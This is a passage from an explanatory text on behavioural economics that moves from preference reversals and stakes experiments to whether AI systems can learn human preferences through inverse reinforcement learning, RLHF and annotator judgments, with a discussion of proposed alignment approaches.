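Dealers may have treated the memorabilia as stock to resell, much as the students in the mug experiments treated their tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because List reported in 2004 that experienced traders were also willing to swap mugs for chocolate bars. The traders could have learned a general habit, such as not regarding a swap as a loss. This would remove the endowment effect even if they had learned nothing new about how much they like chocolate.

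Experience also reduces preference reversals, if it costs people enough money. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made people trade at the prices they had stated. Under this method, the woman who chose the P bet but priced it at $3.95 and the $ bet at $7 would buy the $ bet for $7, exchange it for the P bet, which she prefers, and sell that back for $3.95. She would lose $3.05 and own neither bet. After a few rounds of such trades, reversals largely stopped. In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that the effect carried over to other choices where nobody exploited inconsistencies, and that people became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier bets.

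The money pump takes money from anyone whose choices are inconsistent, whatever they prefer. The woman could escape it by lowering her price for the $ bet or by choosing the $ bet in the first place, and she can't tell from her losses which is right. So the experiments show that people can learn to be consistent, which is less than Plott's hypothesis claims.

Market experience can also produce new inconsistencies. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer reported in 2009 that repeated auctions made the usual preference reversals less common, but people began to reverse in the opposite direction, choosing the $ bet and pricing the P bet higher. Someone who buys the $ bet loses two times out of three, so after a few rounds she may no longer want to pay much for it. If the auctions had revealed a settled preference, both kinds of reversal should have declined.

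In 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found another problem with repeated markets. People's bids moved towards the previous round's price, even though that price gave no information about their own tastes. In the auctions for unpleasant noise, bids also converged within each group but not between groups. Bids in a market can therefore converge because people copy a price rather than discover their own values.

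Professional golfers have about as much practice and feedback as anyone. A tournament's prizes depend on the total number of strokes, so every putt counts the same. But each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need, and players may treat it as a reference point. A 2011 study by Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer analysed more than 2.5 million putts. Golfers were about 2 percentage points less likely to hole a putt to finish one stroke under par than a comparable putt to make par, as if they tried harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

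A player often attempts a par putt after missing an earlier putt on the same green, so he has already seen how the ball rolls there. Pope and Schweitzer controlled for this in several ways, and the difference between par and birdie putts remained. It may persist because a golfer would need a great many putts to notice a gap of 2 percentage points in his own record. A trader who loses $3.05 to an experimenter, by contrast, knows at once what went wrong.

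### Do higher stakes help?

In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that had varied how much participants earned. Most often, payment had no effect on average performance, though it tended to make the results less variable. It helped most in tasks where extra effort brings better answers, such as remembering things or doing dull work carefully. Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated case in which people violated a theory of rational choice at low stakes and obeyed it at high ones.

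Most of those payments were small compared with the stakes in buying a house or choosing a pension. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues therefore ran experiments in 2023 with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, where their budget went further. They offered students either no bonus, about $1.30 or about $130 for a good answer. The largest bonus was more than a typical month's income. The questions tested for four well-known errors, including anchoring on irrelevant numbers and giving the first answer that comes to mind.

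Students facing the largest bonus took 40% longer to answer, so they were trying. Their performance improved slightly or not at all, and none of the errors disappeared. This counts against the simplest resource-rational account, under which the man pricing his chair should get much closer to the right figure when errors cost him ten times as much. A defender could reply that effort helps only people who know a better procedure, and that these students didn't. On that view, the errors come more from limited knowledge than from a tendency to save effort.

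All these questions had correct answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether high stakes change preferences. Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested this in 2002 with their list of lotteries. People became more risk averse when the real payoffs were multiplied by 20, 50 or 90, but not when imaginary payoffs were. A fixed amount of noise in how people perceive money can't explain this, since it should make them equally cautious, relative to the stakes, at every scale. Ordinary expected utility could explain why people became more cautious as the stakes rose, but not why many of them were already cautious when only a few dollars were at stake.

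## Can an AI system infer what people want from what they choose?

Economists often judge a policy by whether it gives people what they would choose for themselves. That standard is ambiguous when the same person would express a different preference if someone reworded the options or asked for a price instead of a choice. Designers of AI systems face the same problem, because many of these systems learn what to do from people's choices and ratings.

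### Counting only the choices that agree

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule that ranks option A above option B for a person only if she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the context. Suppose a woman in a cafeteria takes fruit or cake depending on which is nearer the front, but never takes crisps when there is fruit. The rule ranks fruit above crisps and leaves fruit and cake unranked.

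Under this rule, a single price becomes a range. If the woman would pay at most $3 for a mug but wouldn't sell it for less than $7, she prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $8 to the mug, whether she is buying or selling. The rule can't rank the mug against $5. It also can't produce a circular ranking. If it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, she would have to turn down all three when someone offered them together.

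The more contexts economists consider, the fewer of a person's options they can rank from her choices. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard a choice when separate evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options. For example, if a tourist in London steps in front of a bus because she looked the wrong way, her choice isn't evidence that she wanted to be hit.

Many behavioural economists go further and try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this "preference purification" for assuming that each person has a perfectly rational agent inside them, behind a faulty psychology. Even with unlimited attention, memory and powers of reasoning, the woman in the cafeteria might still want cake more when she sees it first, because logic doesn't determine which dessert she should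 want. The criticism is weaker when a choice has a right answer. If someone miscalculates the average amount of money in 100 boxes, an economist can correct the mistake without knowing their tastes.

### Separating goals from biases

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from her behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse version, the system observes a person and looks for a reward function that would explain what she does. It can then pursue the same goals in new situations, perhaps more effectively than she can.

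An AI system's inferences from a person's choices depend on how well its designers assume she pursues her goals. Designers commonly assume that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × its expected utility), which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises. If β is zero, she acts at random, and if β is very large, she almost always takes the action with the highest expected utility. With two options, this is the logit model. The assumption allows for random mistakes but not systematic biases.

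Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that without some such assumption, behaviour can't reveal goals at all. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", meaning whatever process turns goals into actions. Suppose a man takes cake instead of fruit every day. At least three descriptions fit his behaviour perfectly:

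| Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What an assistant should order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Fruit |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards | Either |

More observations don't help. Even if the system saw the man choose from every possible menu, it could reverse the sign of every reward, assume that he always picks the option with the lowest reward, and predict the same choices.

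Telling the system to prefer simpler explanations would do little to rule out the second description, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the rewards and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so the second description is about as simple as the first. They also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic description would be more complicated than all three, because it would have to specify each of the man's biases in detail, such as how far an arbitrary number changes what he will pay for chocolate.

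People infer each other's wishes every day, so they must rely on assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want rules out the second description. It doesn't settle whether the man wants cake, or wants fruit and gives in to temptation, which is what an assistant would most need to know.

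### Putting biases into the model

Early attempts to solve this problem specified likely biases in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. If k = 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 versus 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 versus 3.23). A person who discounts this way would plan to wait for the $110, then abandon that plan once the $100 was available immediately.

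In one example, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Across three trips, she ends up with doughnuts twice and at the café once. A model that allowed for temptation still gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a model without that bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When 120 people judged similar routes, they too favoured explanations based on temptation. But this agreement shows only that the model's inferences about other people resemble those of the human judges, and both could rest on the same wrong assumption.

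Designers who assume the wrong bias can make a system's inferences about preferences worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but a system that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing all night.

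Shah and colleagues tried training a neural network to learn the biases of simulated people moving around a grid. To avoid the impossibility result, they either gave the system information about what the people wanted in some of the tasks or assumed that the people were close to optimal. Learning a bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and the resulting loss in performance was much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

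Later models treat many errors as the result of limited time and computing power, which lets a system infer a goal even from a failed plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this approach may avoid the impossibility result because it assumes that people use their limited resources sensibly. But that is another normative assumption, and it only loosely constrains what a system can infer as long as nobody can observe how much effort thinking takes.

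### Learning from pairs of answers

Developers of large language models ask people for judgments directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The scores usually come from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

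chance of preferring answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and training adjusts them to make the annotators' judgments as likely as possible. If annotators picked A over B 75% of the time, the best-fitting value of r_A − r_B is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 1.10.

The formula assumes that each answer has one score, whatever it is compared with, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time. The formula also can't tell a group where everyone leans slightly towards A from one where three-quarters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

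Random judgments do limited damage. Suppose response A would beat response B in 90% of careful judgments, but 40% of all judgments are coin flips. A still wins 74% of the time, though the difference in scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05. But an influence that pushes most annotators the same way, such as the wording of the question, can change which response wins.

Pooling can cause trouble even when everyone's preferences are fixed. Suppose 55 annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A, and each person compares every pair. A wins 110 comparisons and B wins 145, so the reward model scores B highest, though a majority prefers A to B. If the developers drop C, A scores highest. The group's scores then violate context independence, even though no individual's ranking does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that RLHF is equivalent in this respect to a Borda count, a voting system that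 ranks candidates by how many rivals voters place below them.

### The same annotator, different ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine them. Some answers may be what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in two datasets where the same person had rated two very similar items:

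| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Language models' answers | How harmful a request was |
| Similar pairs rated by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with ratings at least 15 points apart | 19.9% | 35.7% |
| The median person's share of such pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two percentages for PRISM can both be right only if the people who rated many of the pairs were much more consistent than the others. In PluriHarms, the 35.7% includes pairs in which one request was more harmful than the other, so different ratings weren't always a mistake. The best test of description invariance is the three pairs of requests that differed only in wording. For those pairs, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

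Some people in the PRISM dataset rated the same answer more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors and one as a real but unsettled view. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

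These 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having ratings at least 15 points apart. The categories are also less informative than they look, because the main difference between a non-attitude and a constructed preference was whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. Greetings were therefore bound to be classed as non-attitudes.

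Inconsistency could affect what a model learns about harm. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. This gap may come partly from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything above 90 can't contradict herself by much. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests, though removing people at random would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

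They also discuss several other ways to read their results:

- Better statistical models of noise could absorb the inconsistencies.
- Errors may average out in large datasets and hardly affect the finished system.
- Annotators may simply not have been paying attention.
- The problem may be uncommon in other datasets.

In reply to the third objection, they say the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, though someone can pass a check and still skim a greeting. They accept that nobody yet knows how common the problem is or how much it matters for finished models.

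### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated some questions by design, which gives a better estimate of how often people change their answers. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 choices, with six scenarios appearing twice. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

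Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario. If someone does so at random 20% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time. Answers were most stable when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient.

Keswani and colleagues take the link between difficulty and changed choices as a sign that the changes weren't just random noise. But random utility models also predict that people will switch more often between options of similar value. Stronger evidence of real change is that, for the least stable participants, models trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead they predicted.

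Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Their choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Is predicting choices enough?

In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It generally predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did.

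Predicting a particular person is harder. A digital twin is a language model that receives detailed information about someone so that it can answer as she would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to over 500 questions and compared the twins with the same people on 164 new outcomes. The average correlation was only 0.20. The table shows how close different methods came to people's answers, where 100% would be a perfect match:

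| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 74.8% |
| Demographic facts only | 74.6% |
| None | 73.4% |
| None (random answers, no language model) | 62.9% |

Earlier results were more encouraging. In one study, digital twins built from two-hour interviews matched people's answers to a social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues say they couldn't check how closely the interviews had covered the survey's questions.

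Even a perfect twin wouldn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result already assumes that the system can predict everything a person does. A perfect twin of the woman who chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet would do the same. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes she could stop, and a model could predict every cigarette she smokes while still being wrong about what she values.

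Good predictions could still help researchers apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule by making it easy to check which rankings hold across many contexts. But this would work only if digital twins reproduced people's inconsistencies, and Peng and colleagues found that their twins were too rational.

### Measurement, norms and influence

One response is to measure preferences better. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating and rewording some questions, then giving less weight to answers that change. Others prefer to keep every answer and estimate how reliable each annotator is. Both approaches help with careless answers, but neither shows which answer a system should follow when two carefully considered answers conflict.

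Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that alignment should rely less on observed behaviour and more on explicit principles, because people are better at stating rational axioms than at following them. The experiments in which people reconsidered their violations of such axioms had mixed results, so they only partly support this claim.

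Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. Under their proposal, a good assistant would learn what its user wants, but also recognise that some of her preferences are incomplete and help her decide without pretending to know which option is best. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. Relying on norms avoids the need to find a complete ranking of each user's preferences. But someone still has to establish the norms, and the reactor requests show that judgments of harm can depend on wording too.

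Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus more on how AI systems change what people want. They treat a person's preferences as evolving in response to the system's actions and interface design, and would limit which changes the system may cause. For example, the system should not increase conflict between the person's immediate wants and long-term values, and the person should still approve of the outcome when looking back.

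The second condition has a weakness, because a system that had made someone dependent on it might also have made her approve of the dependence. Kanwal and Tran therefore want separate limits on manipulation. An earlier proposal by Micah Carroll and colleagues required a system to do at least as well as inaction according to every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always meets that requirement, and often few other actions would. Kanwal and Tran's approach is less restrictive, but their system would still need normative assumptions to infer people's changing preferences from behaviour and feedback.

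### Judgments that are stable enough

Human feedback can still be useful. Participants in the kidney study gave their usual answer about 94% of the time in the most stable scenario. On the reworded requests in PluriHarms, 71% of people's ratings stayed within 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues think that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another.

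Inconsistent ratings may also make the problem look worse than it is for systems that learn from comparisons. Anchors changed the prices students gave but hardly affected how they ranked similar products. Likewise, an annotator who rates a greeting at 10 one day and 100 another might still reliably pick the better of two greetings.

Comparisons have their own drawback, because annotators see two answers side by side while users normally see one. As with Hsee's music dictionaries, this can change which features people find easy to judge. Annotators may reward an answer for being more thorough than the other one, when a user who saw only that answer would mainly notice that it was long.
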